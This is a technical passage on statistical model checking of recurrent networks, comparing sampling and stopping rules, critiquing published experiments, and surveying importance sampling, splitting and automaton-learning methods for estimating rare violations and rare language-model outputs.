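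The extra randomness gives the relative error exactly the same distribution for every q, so a computer can find the smallest r that meets the guarantee. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Huber's text gives 388 violations, but his table corresponds to 385, and recalculating the probabilities supports the table. At q = 1%, 385 violations take about 38,500 runs. Someone who already knew q and chose the best fixed n would still need 37,550, so there are very few runs left to save.

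The method has two small drawbacks. Two people with identical runs can get slightly different estimates, because their random amounts differ. It also wastes some runs when q is large, since a plain count of runs varies less than the randomised total. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) recovers much of this loss by first estimating roughly and then using a plain count. The gain is negligible at a rate of 10% but can be more than threefold at 90%.

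### The three-step algorithm in Grosu and Smolka's estimation mode

Dagum and colleagues also gave a longer procedure, which Grosu and Smolka call the optimal approximation algorithm and use in estimation mode. It can estimate the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. Here the quantity is 1 for a clean run and 0 for a violation, so the average is the satisfaction rate p. The three steps are:

1. Run the stopping rule with a looser margin, √η or 1/2, whichever is smaller, and a risk of δ/3. This gives a rough estimate p̂.
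2. Draw Υ₂ × η/p̂ pairs of runs and average half the squared difference within each pair. This estimates the variance, p(1 − p). Let ρ̂ be this average or ηp̂, whichever is larger.
3. Draw Υ₂ × ρ̂/p̂² new runs. The share of clean runs among them is the final estimate.

The constant Υ₂ is 2(1 + √η)(1 + 2√η)(1 + ln(3/2)/ln(2/δ)) × Υ, which is nearly five times Υ when η = 0.1.

The second step exists because results that vary little need fewer runs. If p is 99%, most pairs agree, so the variance is small and the third step is short. With η = 1% and δ = 5%, the whole procedure takes about 11,000 runs, compared with about 108,000 for the stopping rule alone.

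This saving matters little for yes-or-no results, though. When p is close to 1, a relative margin on p is nearly the same as an absolute one, and a fixed sample of about 9,900 runs with the exact binomial interval gives the same accuracy. The procedure is more useful for quantities such as the fraction of a text that a fault affects, where the average doesn't determine the variance.

A relative margin on p also gives a poor estimate of q. If p̂ is 0.99 and the margin is 10%, p could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, so q could be anywhere from zero to 10%. An engineer who wants a relative margin on the violation rate has to count violations. But applying the three-step procedure to violations would take about 620,000 runs at q = 1%, η = 10% and δ = 5%, more than five times as many as the stopping rule.

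Counting clean runs can also take a very long time when nearly every run is a violation. At p = 0.1%, the stopping rule needs about 1.2 million runs to collect 1,167 clean ones. If it counted violations instead, it would finish after about 1,168 runs.

Grosu and Smolka warn that estimation mode may not terminate if the automaton has fewer than Υ₁ non-accepting (clean) lassos. This condition is wrong if it refers to distinct lassos, because the program can draw the same lasso many times. Their four-state example has only three clean lassos, but a random walk draws a clean one with probability 7/8, so the stopping rule would collect 1,167 clean runs after about 1,334 draws. The program terminates with probability one unless p, the probability of a clean run, is zero, although a very small p can make the wait too long in practice.

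### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Often a tester only needs to decide whether the violation rate is acceptable, not estimate it. Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not. Aichernig and Schumi give the formulas in *Statistical Model Checking Meets Property-Based Testing* and build the test into a tool for ordinary software testing.

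Suppose a violation rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not, and the engineer tolerates a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the network and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting it. After every run, the program updates a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results so far are at a 3% rate than at 1%.

- A violation adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.0986.
- A clean run adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204.
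- If the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, the program rejects the network.
- If the score falls to −2.944, the program accepts it.

With no violations, the program accepts after 145 runs. Each violation cancels about 54 clean runs, so one violation delays acceptance but can't cause rejection by itself.

| Violations so far | Accepts at run | Rejects if the latest violation comes no later than run |
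|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | Never |
| 2 | 254 | Never |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 290 runs on average if q is 1% and about 200 if q is 3%. The average is highest, at about 390, when q is close to 1.8%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same two risks needs about 520.

MC² limits only the risk of passing a bad network. With a threshold of 3% and a risk of 5%, it passes a network after 99 runs without a violation, which is fewer runs than Wald's test needs. But a network with an acceptable violation rate of 1% completes 99 such runs only 37% of the time. Wald's test accepts the same network about 95% of the time, because it allows for the few violations expected at that rate.

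The test gives no guarantee for violation rates between 1% and 3%, and near 1.8% both answers are about equally likely. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if users treat this gap as the margin of error. Narrowing the gap requires more runs.

The test is also useful only if choosing between the two rates is enough. Aichernig and Schumi tried it on a software counter that fails to go up on 1% of its increments. They tested whether the probability of a correct run of ten commands was closer to 95% or 90%, with a 1% risk of error in each direction, and the result was 95%. That is plausible, since the true figure would be about 95% if about half the commands were increments. But the test would also have given 95% for a counter that never failed.

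### What the same two parameters mean in different algorithms

Many papers state their guarantees as a margin and a risk, but the same values can express quite different guarantees. With both set to 0.1, MC² needs at most 22 runs, while the algorithm in Grosu and Smolka's 2004 paper, also used in decision mode, needs 1,257.

The 2004 algorithm follows the three-step estimation procedure and stops early only if it finds a counterexample. If it finds none, the second step takes 419 pairs of runs and the third takes 419 single runs, for a total of 1,257. The first step would add 156 more, which the published figure seems to leave out.

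| Rule, with 0.1 for both parameters | Runs | Guarantee, at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| MC² | At most 22 | If q is at least 10%, the check finds a violation |
| Hoeffding's formula | 150 | q̂ is within ten percentage points of q |
| 2004 algorithm, if every run is clean | 1,257 | p̂ is within 10% of p |
| Stopping rule, counting violations | 948/q | q̂ is within 10% of q |

After 1,257 clean runs, Grosu and Smolka conclude that p is at least 1/1.1, which puts q below about 9%. But by the MC² formula, these runs rule out violation rates above 0.18% at the same 10% risk. Only 22 runs would have been enough to rule out rates above 10%, and the 19-hour check of twenty dining philosophers could have taken about 20 minutes.

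### Checking the results too often

All the fixed-sample guarantees assume that the engineer chose the number of runs before seeing any results. In practice, it's tempting to check the interval from time to time and stop when it looks good.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to show that q is below 5%, with a 5% risk of being wrong. Fifty-nine runs without a violation would be enough, but a violation occurs on run 40. One violation in 93 runs would also be enough, so the engineer continues to 93. If a second violation occurs by then, the engineer continues to 124, where two would be acceptable, and so on. Each of these tests is valid if the engineer commits to it in advance, but not if the engineer tries them in turn, as the chances for a network with a true rate of exactly 5% show.

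| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance of passing this test alone | Chance of having passed by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

After four attempts, the risk of a wrong claim is more than twice the stated 5%, and it keeps growing. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) consider the usual intervals that contain q̂, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson. They prove that if the stated risk is small and fixed, then for some true rates an engineer who recalculates such an interval after every run will, with probability one, eventually get one that excludes the true rate. They found this mistake in most of the earlier work on their own problem, checking systems that combine chance with choices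 of action, and they say it invalidates the correctness proofs.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough causes a similar problem, even if nobody prefers a particular result. The exact interval is narrower when q̂ is close to zero, so the program tends to stop after an unusually long series of runs without a violation. Budde and colleagues calculated how often the resulting interval contains the true rate and found that, for some rates, it does so less often than the stated confidence level. Even so, this stopping rule was the default in UPPAAL SMC, a well-known tool.

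MC² avoids the problem, even though it checks the result after every run, because the network passes only if no run violates the property. Stopping at the r-th violation and Wald's test are also safe, because their guarantees account for the stopping rule.

One remedy for other rules is to sample in two stages and split the risk between them. Suppose the first 500 runs show, at a 1% risk, that q is below 10%. The worst case for the second stage is then a q of 10% instead of 50%, so it needs only about 3,900 runs for a margin of one percentage point at a 4% risk. The total is about 4,400 runs instead of 9,701.

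Another remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide the risk among them. With five looks, giving each interval a 1% risk keeps the total within 5%. If the number of looks has no limit, the shares must shrink fast enough to add up to 5%, but not so fast that the intervals stop improving. Halving the share each time is too fast for evenly spaced looks. With a look every 100 runs and Hoeffding's inequality, the margin never gets below 5.9 points. Shares in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on work better. After 10,000 runs, they give a margin of 2.6 points, compared with 6.0 for halving and 1.4 for a single planned look.

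The most flexible remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain q. The program can therefore stop after any run. In the version by Kueffner and colleagues, the program uses the earlier runs to predict the chance of a violation before each new run. For each candidate value of q, it divides the probability of the observed results under these predictions by their probability under the candidate. It discards the candidate once this ratio passes 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% risk. The probability that the ratio for the true q ever passes 1/δ is at most δ.

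If the predictions start from the assumption that every q is equally likely, the interval after n runs with k violations contains every q for which the probability of exactly k violations is at least δ/(n + 1). For 37 violations in 738 runs, this gives 2.6% to 8.6%. The interval is nearly twice as wide as the exact one for a fixed sample (3.6% to 6.8%), but still narrower than Hoeffding's.

The number of extra runs is larger if there are no violations. Ruling out a rate of 1% at a 5% risk takes 984 clean runs with this rule, compared with 299 for MC². A confidence sequence is probably worth the extra runs mainly when nobody knows in advance how long sampling will continue.

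### Choosing a rule

The figures in this table are for a risk of 5%. For Wald's test, this is the risk of each kind of mistake.

| What the engineer needs | Rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| To fail a network for any violation, and to detect rates of 1% or more | Stop at the first violation (MC²) | At most 299 |
| q to within one percentage point | Fixed number of runs with the exact binomial interval | 9,701, or fewer in two stages if q is far from 50% |
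| The rough size of q | Stop at the 20th violation, up to a set maximum | About 20/q |
| q to within 10% of its value | Huber's randomised rule, stopping at the 385th violation | About 385/q, which is 1,925 at q = 20% and 38,500 at q = 1% |
| To accept networks with q = 1% and reject those with q = 3% | Wald's test | About 145 to 390 on average for rates up to 3% |
| To look at the results at any time and stop at will | Confidence sequence | No set number, but more than a fixed sample for the same accuracy |

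## Reading the experiments on character-predicting networks

Vengertsev and Sherman checked six properties on their two next-character networks. They sampled each network's transition system without first reducing it to a smaller automaton. They also explored the models exhaustively, so they could compare the sampled results with the true ones.

The experiments were meant to measure to what extent the networks satisfied the properties and how many samples an accurate answer takes. Both aims require estimation mode. A program that stops at the first counterexample, as Grosu and Smolka's does in decision mode, would almost certainly return "false" both for a network that fails on 5% of runs and for one that fails on 60%, and it would produce no satisfaction rate to compare with the true one.

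Vengertsev and Sherman found that the networks satisfied the state properties better than the temporal ones. Checking a state property commonly required only a small fraction of the model, while checking temporal properties required up to 20% of its possible runs. They judged neither network safe enough. These findings are plausible, but each could depend on how long the runs were, how many runs were possible and how the properties were worded.

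### Why state properties might hold more often

A long run gives a network many chances to fail. If each step has a 1% chance of a fault, independently of the other steps, the chance that a run of 100 steps contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Steps in the run | Runs with a fault, at 0.1% per step | Runs with a fault, at 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
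| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

Scoring a state predicate on single states and a temporal property on whole runs produces a large gap in failure rates even if both kinds of fault are equally common. A temporal property that fails on 40% of 50-step runs might have only about a 1% chance of failing per step, because 1 − 0.6^(1/50) is about 0.01. This advantage doesn't apply to state safety properties, since a single bad state fails the whole run.

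Temporal properties can also have higher satisfaction rates because they have fewer chances to fail. Suppose each text has 200 characters and three full stops, and the network leaves out the space after a full stop 5% of the time. The property "a space follows every full stop" then fails on 14% of texts. A state safety property that fails at only 0.1% of characters fails on 18% of texts, because the program checks it 200 times per text instead of three. The temporal property has the better satisfaction rate even though it fails 50 times as often per check.

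In short texts, the event that triggers a temporal property may not happen. If only 10% of texts contain a full stop followed by another character, and the network omits the space after the full stop in 20% of those, the overall satisfaction rate is 98%. Most of the texts satisfy the property only because the event never happens in them. It's more informative to report the rate among texts where the event happens, which is 80% in this example.

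The thresholds in state properties matter too. A 30-symbol predictor's probabilities add up to 1, so at least one character always has a probability of 1/30 or more, and the property "some next character always has a probability of at least 3%" can never fail. With a threshold of 50%, it would probably fail on almost every text. A person who writes six properties can make either kind look easier to satisfy by choosing different numbers.

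The two kinds of property may still really differ. Training adjusts a next-character network to predict one character at a time, and many state properties test exactly those predictions, while closing a bracket also depends on memory. To test whether forgetting is the cause, an engineer could feed the network texts with an open bracket 5, 20 or 60 characters back, and compare the probability it gives to a closing bracket where one would be natural. This probability should fall with distance if the network forgets, and stay about the same if the gap comes only from run length.

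### What "up to 20% of computations" means

The number of runs needed for a given absolute margin of error hardly depends on how many runs are possible. By Hoeffding's formula, 738 runs are enough for a margin of five percentage points, with a 5% risk of exceeding it, whether the model has a thousand possible runs or a million. The percentage of possible runs sampled therefore depends on the model's size as much as on how hard the property is to check.

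The table compares a fixed number of runs with 20% of the possible texts. If a generator chooses among ten characters at each step, that 20% grows tenfold with each added character.

| Length of text | Possible texts | 738 runs as a share of them | 20% of the texts | Margin with that many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 74% | 200 | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 10,000 | 7.4% | 2,000 | 3.0 points |
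| 5 | 100,000 | 0.74% | 20,000 | 0.96 points |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 200,000 | 0.30 points |

The finding that temporal properties require 20% of all runs probably applies only to models small enough to explore exhaustively. Even a 20-character text would then need 2 × 10¹⁹ runs, which would take more than 600 years at a billion runs a second, yet 738 runs would still give a margin of five percentage points.

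In a very small model, the program can save some work by never drawing the same text twice. Of 738 random draws from 1,000 equally likely texts, only about 522 will be different. By the usual normal approximation, a program that skips repeats needs about 280 of the 1,000 texts for a five-point margin, compared with about 385 out of a million. A thousandfold increase in the number of possible texts therefore raises the number of runs by less than half.

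Temporal properties could also need a larger share of runs simply because fewer runs satisfy them. Estimating a satisfaction rate to within a fixed absolute margin takes the most runs when the rate is near 50%. Suppose a state property holds on 95% of runs and a temporal one on 70%. A margin of two percentage points then takes about 460 runs for the state property and about 2,000 for the temporal one. In a model with 10,000 possible texts, these are 4.6% and 20% of the total. These rates are invented, but they show that the published pattern could arise even if order in time doesn't make a property harder to sample.

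The pattern could reverse if the engineer defines accuracy by a relative margin of error. If the state property fails on 5% of runs and the temporal property on 30%, estimating each violation rate to within 10% of its value takes about eight times as many runs for the state property.

The exhaustive count must also weight each text by the probability the sampler gives it. If the sampler draws texts with the network's own probabilities but the count treats every possible text equally, the two rates will differ no matter how many runs the program draws. An engineer who expects them to agree might keep sampling much longer than necessary.

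### Many states from few runs

Testing a state predicate can also seem to take little compute because one run of 100 characters supplies 100 states. Fifty runs supply 5,000 states, but a formula for independent samples doesn't apply with n = 5,000, because the states within a run are not independent. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so a state that fails the predicate often has neighbours that fail too.

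The effect can be large. Suppose the correlation between the results at neighbouring states is 0.9, and each extra step between states multiplies it by 0.9. The share of states that fail in a run of 100 then varies between runs as much as it would with about six independent states. The 5,000 states are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, so the typical error is about four times what the formula gives for 5,000.

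Text generators can fail in ways that make this worse. Suppose 5% of a network's runs get stuck repeating a phrase halfway through, and every state from then on violates the predicate. Then 2.5% of all states fail, but only in those runs. About 8% of 50-run samples will contain no such run, leaving the engineer with 5,000 clean states and no sign of the fault.

One safe way to handle the correlation is to treat each run as a single observation. The program calculates the share of failing states in each run and averages these shares over independent runs. Each share is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 738 runs again give the average at least a 95% chance of being within five percentage points of the true value. Longer runs often make the average less variable, but they don't reduce the number of runs the formula requires.

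### Whether the networks are safe enough

Vengertsev and Sherman motivate their work with the use of recurrent networks in critical systems in medicine and cars. In such systems, a violation rate high enough to show up in a few hundred runs is probably too high. Next-character predictors are convenient to test, but a missing space in generated text doesn't do comparable harm, so calling such a network unsafe requires choosing a maximum violation rate for a particular use.

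It helps to compare a network's violation rate with that of its training text. The rule that a space follows every full stop, for example, fails inside "3.14" and "e.g." Suppose 2% of the 200-character passages in the training text break the rule. A network that breaks it in 2% of its own texts may simply have learned to write like its source, but if it breaks the rule in 10% of them, most of the violations are probably the network's own errors. The passages and the generated texts need to be the same length, because longer texts have more chances to break the rule.

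This comparison fits Khmelnitsky and colleagues' remark that formal specifications are often unavailable in machine learning and that the training set can be considered an approximate specification. The comparison has limits, though, because if people often leave brackets open in the training text, a network that copies them will match its source and still violate the property. An engineer who needs every bracket closed should judge the network by the property and use the training text only to find where the violations come from.

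### Probability as a share of the output region

In 2019, Mangal and colleagues suggested that checking probabilistic properties of neural networks would require combining sampling with symbolic techniques, which reason about whole sets of inputs at once. Liang and colleagues published a study in 2024 that combined the two for recurrent networks. Their networks read sequences of real-valued vectors and use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

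Their method works on polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, such as polygons in two dimensions. For a specification with an input condition φ, an output condition ψ and a sequence length k, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Translate φ into linear inequalities on all the numbers in the input sequence. "Until", for example, becomes a choice among the k positions where the awaited event could happen. The sequences that satisfy φ then form one or more polyhedra.
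2. Push these polyhedra through the network, layer by layer and time step by time step.
3. When a polyhedron gets too many corners, replace it with a simpler one that encloses it.
4. Compare the resulting output region with ψ. If the whole region satisfies ψ, so does every output that a permitted input can produce.
5. Otherwise, trace the outputs backwards to find out which ones a permitted input can really produce, and which are only there because of the simplification in step 3.

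The third step is necessary because ReLU can split a polyhedron in two. Suppose a rectangle runs from −1 to 1 horizontally and from 0 to 1 vertically. Applying ReLU to the horizontal coordinate leaves the right half unchanged and flattens the left half onto a vertical line. In higher dimensions, if a polyhedron has 50 corners on each side of the split, the result can have on the order of 2,500 corners.

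The enclosing polyhedron must have the same dimension as the original. If the program enclosed a flat region in a solid one, a random point in the solid would have zero probability of landing in the flat region, so sampling could not measure its share.

Liang and colleagues' program answers the qualitative question by dividing the suspect outputs into parts and tracing them back one at a time. It stops at the first part that a permitted input can reach, which is the same rule that decision mode follows. It answers the quantitative question by using Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how much of the output region satisfies ψ. Liang and colleagues consider the quantitative answer far more useful because it can give a probabilistic guarantee about the network's behaviour.

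However, Liang and colleagues define this "probability" as the volume of the outputs that satisfy ψ divided by the volume of all the outputs that permitted inputs can produce. This ratio does not depend on how many inputs lead to each output, so it is not the satisfaction rate p that plain sampling estimates.

For example, suppose a network reads one number x between 0 and 1. Its output equals x up to x = 0.9, then rises nine times as steeply and reaches 1.8 at x = 1. The property requires the output to be at most 0.9. If every input is equally likely, 90% of runs satisfy the property. But the outputs range from 0 to 1.8 and only half of that range satisfies it, so Liang and colleagues' ratio is 50%.

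The ratio can also hide violations completely. Suppose the output is zero for every x up to 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that, and the property is that the output is above zero. Half the inputs violate the property, but they all produce the output 0, and a single point has no length, so the ratio is 100%. This case matters in practice because ReLU networks easily produce exact zeros.

If the outputs have no upper limit, the opposite can happen. A network that returns any non-negative input unchanged gets a ratio of zero for the property "the output is at most 1,000", even if no input in real use exceeds 10, because the interval from 0 to 1,000 is a vanishing fraction of an infinite range.

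The backward tracing might also cause errors. It can produce a growing number of regions, so Liang and colleagues keep a limited set of points sampled from them and stop early if a step eliminates all the points. A small region could contain a valid input that none of the sampled points represents. The program would then treat a real violation as a product of the simplification.

The method would also need some changes to work on a next-character predictor. Each character usually enters a network as its own vector, and a finite set of points has no volume in the ordinary sense. Many recurrent networks also use activation functions other than ReLU, and these functions turn flat faces into curved ones. The method seems better suited to networks that read continuous measurements, where an engineer cares more about which outputs are possible than about how often each one occurs.

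### Later work

No one appears to have repeated Vengertsev and Sherman's experiments. Their university's record of the paper lists two Scopus citations, which suggests that few researchers have built on it. Liang and colleagues knew of only one earlier work that supported quantitative verification of recurrent networks, and their own study measures a different quantity. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiments on classifiers don't test the findings either, because their plain sampling stops at the first wrongly accepted word.

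An engineer could repeat the experiment with little computing power by training a small next-character network, restricting it to ten characters per step, and estimating the same properties on texts of four, five and six characters, with an exhaustive count each time. The million six-character texts take only six million updates. If the number of runs needed for a two-point margin stays near 2,000 or below as the number of texts grows a hundredfold, the 20% comes from the size of the model. If the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of texts, the sampler probably isn't drawing independent runs from the distribution that the count assumes.

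## What to use when plain sampling is too slow

Estimating a violation rate q by plain sampling takes about 100/q runs for a typical relative error of 10%. At q = 0.001 that is 100,000 runs, which take about half a minute at the speed of Khmelnitsky and colleagues' plain sampler. If the network fails once in a million runs, the same accuracy takes 100 million runs and nine hours. At one failure in a billion, it takes more than a year.

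Several methods avoid some of this work. Importance sampling and importance splitting make violations more common in the samples, then correct the estimate to account for the change. Other methods learn an automaton from the network, solve equations that describe its runs, or add up the probabilities of its most likely outputs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, one in which violations are common, and weights each run to undo the change. Let P(w) be the original probability of run w and P′(w) its probability under the new distribution. Let V(w) be 1 if w violates the property and 0 if not. Then

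q = Σ P(w) × V(w) = Σ P′(w) × [P(w)/P′(w)] × V(w).

The program draws runs from P′, gives each violating run w the weight P(w)/P′(w) and each clean run zero, and averages these weights. The average is unbiased for any P′ that can produce every violating run.

For example, suppose every run begins just after an opening bracket, and the network has a 5% chance of closing the bracket at each character. A run violates the property if the bracket is still open after 200 characters. The violation rate is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.0035%, so plain sampling needs about 2.85 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

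The program can instead override the network and close the bracket with a probability of 1%, leaving the other characters in their usual proportions. About 13.4% of runs then violate the property. Each of the 200 characters in a violating run had a 99% chance of leaving the bracket open, compared with 95% under the original distribution, so every violating run gets the weight (0.95/0.99)²⁰⁰, or 0.00026. Multiplying 13.4% by this weight gives 0.0035% again. About 650 runs are enough for a 10% error.

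The example works well because the engineer knew how the network fails. Suppose the network also has a second fault: after one opening bracket in 10,000, it writes a full stop and then never closes the bracket. The true violation rate is now about 0.0135%. The new distribution doesn't make that full stop more likely, so about 94% of checks with 650 runs never include it. Their estimates are about a quarter of the true rate, with no sign of a problem. Most of the other 6% include it once, with a weight of 1, and give estimates nearly twelve times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but hardly any check gives an estimate close to the true rate.

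Weighted runs also give less information as they get longer, because the weight is a product over all the characters. If the change of distribution typically alters each character's probability by about 10% in either direction, roughly seven weighted runs of 200 characters give as much information as one unweighted run. At 1,000 characters, it takes about 22,000 weighted runs.

The program also needs P(w) for each run, at least relative to P′(w). A text generator supplies this probability, and a formula gives it for random words, but it is unknown for inputs logged from real use.

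### Importance splitting

Importance splitting divides the route to a violation into stages without changing the network's probabilities. The violation rate is the probability of passing the first stage, times the probability of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. Each of these probabilities is much larger than q, so each takes fewer samples to estimate.

In the bracket example, the stages could end at 50, 100, 150 and 200 characters. The program starts 4,800 runs and stops them at 50 characters, when about 7.7% still have an open bracket. It saves the hidden states of those runs, discards the others, and starts 4,800 new runs from the saved states. After four stages, it multiplies the four fractions. With about 7.7% surviving each stage, the product is 0.077 to the fourth power, which is again 0.0035%. Reaching a typical error of about 10% this way takes 19,200 short runs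 instead of 2.85 million longer ones.

Recurrent networks suit this method because the program can restart a run from just the hidden state and the monitor's state.

Splitting fails when nothing measures progress towards a violation. The age of an open bracket is a good measure, but a classifier that accepts a forged command only if it contains one particular ten-character code may give no sign of progress until the tenth character. Splitting can also fail when very few runs survive a stage. Thousands of later runs may then descend from two or three ancestors, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent runs. The second fault in the bracket example is also a problem for splitting, because a full stop that appears once in 10,000 runs is missing from all 4,800 first-stage runs about 62% of the time.

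### Rare outputs of language models

Most of the recent work on rare outputs concerns transformers, which look back over the whole text instead of carrying a hidden state, but the statistical problem is the same. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed them random inputs from eight sources, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words. Each model always output its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and the task was to estimate how often a random input would make it output a given token.

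The tokens' true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs per model and input source, then allowed each method 65,536 runs. In that many runs, plain sampling would have only about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once.

One importance sampling method raises the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. In tests, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

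Both did better than a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. That method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The method gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent.

The ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, as many were, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that anyone who needs these methods in practice won't have the true probabilities needed to fit the formula.

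Parulekar and Liu found that, on the same models and inputs, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate it. Their method applies splitting to activations. It fits a probability distribution to a sample of activations, then moves in stages towards activations that produce the target token. At each stage it keeps the activations closest to producing that token, copies them, and shifts the copies at random.

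When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did best because it mostly overestimated. That bias may suit a safety check, but it doesn't guarantee that any given estimate is an upper limit.

Splitting also greatly underestimated some probabilities, especially for hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the fitted distribution, whose tails didn't match those of the real activations. The true values are uncertain too, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

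Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. This is a reason to keep working on extrapolation, even though it came second in their tests.

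These experiments do not yet check temporal properties, because the event was a single token and Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to sampling whole texts. The method modifies a language model's activations to make harmful answers to a fixed question more common, then reweights the answers to match the original model. A similar approach might work for a recurrent generator, but the weights could become unstable, as described above, for texts of several hundred characters.

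In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour instead of searching for it. For each question in a test set, they take the probability that the model gives a certain harmful output. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict how often questions much more likely to produce that output will turn up in use. Their forecasts were effective even when the test set contained no such questions.

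The prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the extreme values and greatly underestimated their frequency. A small error in the size of extreme values can produce a large error in their frequency. For example, if a score follows a normal distribution, about one value in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% makes these values seem about twenty times rarer than they are.

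### Property-directed verification

The sampler in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' Algorithm 1 learns nothing from the words it has already tried. Their main method, property-directed verification, uses the network's answers to build a small automaton and looks for violations there. It relies on L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton by asking whether particular words belong to a language. The steps are:

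1. L* chooses words, and the program runs the network R on them to see which ones it accepts. When the answers fit together, L* proposes an automaton H.
2. A model checker tests whether H accepts any word that the specification A forbids. This test is exact and fast because both automata are small.
3. If it finds such a word, the program runs the word on R. If R accepts it, the word is a real counterexample and the check ends. If R rejects it, H was wrong, and L* uses the word to correct H.
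4. If H satisfies the specification, the program draws random words and looks for one that R accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word to correct H. If there are none in a large enough sample, the program returns "Property satisfied".

The last step is enough because H accepts only permitted words, so it rejects any forbidden word that R accepts. If words that R accepts and H rejects are rare, violations are therefore at least as rare. The guarantee has the same form as for plain sampling. Step 4 could save some work by checking each word it finds against A immediately, because a forbidden word is already a counterexample. The published algorithm instead passes every such word to L*.

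The program may never finish, because a recurrent network can accept a language that no finite automaton describes exactly.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran this method on the same 138 specifications as plain sampling, with the same ten-minute limit. They also tried extracting a complete automaton and then checking it. The specifications covered 30 networks, trained on random automata with up to 30 states and a five-letter alphabet.

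| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Full extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification was over four times as fast as plain sampling, but this overstates its advantage at finding violations. If the 16 sampling checks that found nothing ran out of time, they account for about 70 seconds of sampling's 92-second average. The 122 successful checks would then have averaged about 25 seconds, close to the 21 for property-directed verification. Plain sampling also found violations of at least 13 specifications that property-directed verification missed.

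The clearest gain is shorter counterexamples, since an engineer can read a word of 11 letters much more easily than one of 111. An engineer can get some of this benefit with less computation by deleting letters from a long counterexample one at a time and keeping each deletion after which the network still wrongly accepts the word.

On the seven contact-tracing networks, plain sampling took 0.48 seconds on average, property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds, and full extraction took about 11 minutes. Every counterexample from property-directed verification was a pair of people who had never met, which shows directly that the network had learned a link that doesn't exist. The sampled counterexamples had a median of 3 people and an average of about 13, which was raised by a single sequence of 71. The final automata had just two states each, far too few to describe the networks but enough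 to suggest words worth trying.

### From one failure to a family

An automaton can also show how to extend a counterexample. In one experiment, the network wrongly accepted the word "abcee", and in the learned automaton the letters "abce" formed a loop from the starting state back to itself. This suggested that the network would also accept "abceabcee", "abceabceabcee" and so on. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried from 1 to 100 repetitions of the loop, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word.

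A program automates this search. For each counterexample, it combines the learned automaton with the specification and looks for loops at every point along the word. It then repeats each loop from 1 to 100 times and tests the resulting words on the network. If more than 20 of them are counterexamples, it reports a "faulty flow". It found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

A faulty flow is good evidence of a systematic error, because a network that fails on a hundred related words has probably learned a wrong rule. But it is little help in estimating the violation rate. With five equally likely letters and a 1% chance of stopping before each letter, "abcee" has a probability of about three in a million. Each extra loop makes the word about 650 times less likely, so all the longer words in the flow together add only about 0.15% to the probability of "abcee".

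### Learning the set of violations

Mayr and colleagues' procedure for learning the set of violating words also uses a version of L*. For each word, the program checks whether the network accepts it and the property forbids it. Every word that meets both conditions is a real counterexample, so there are no false alarms to replay.

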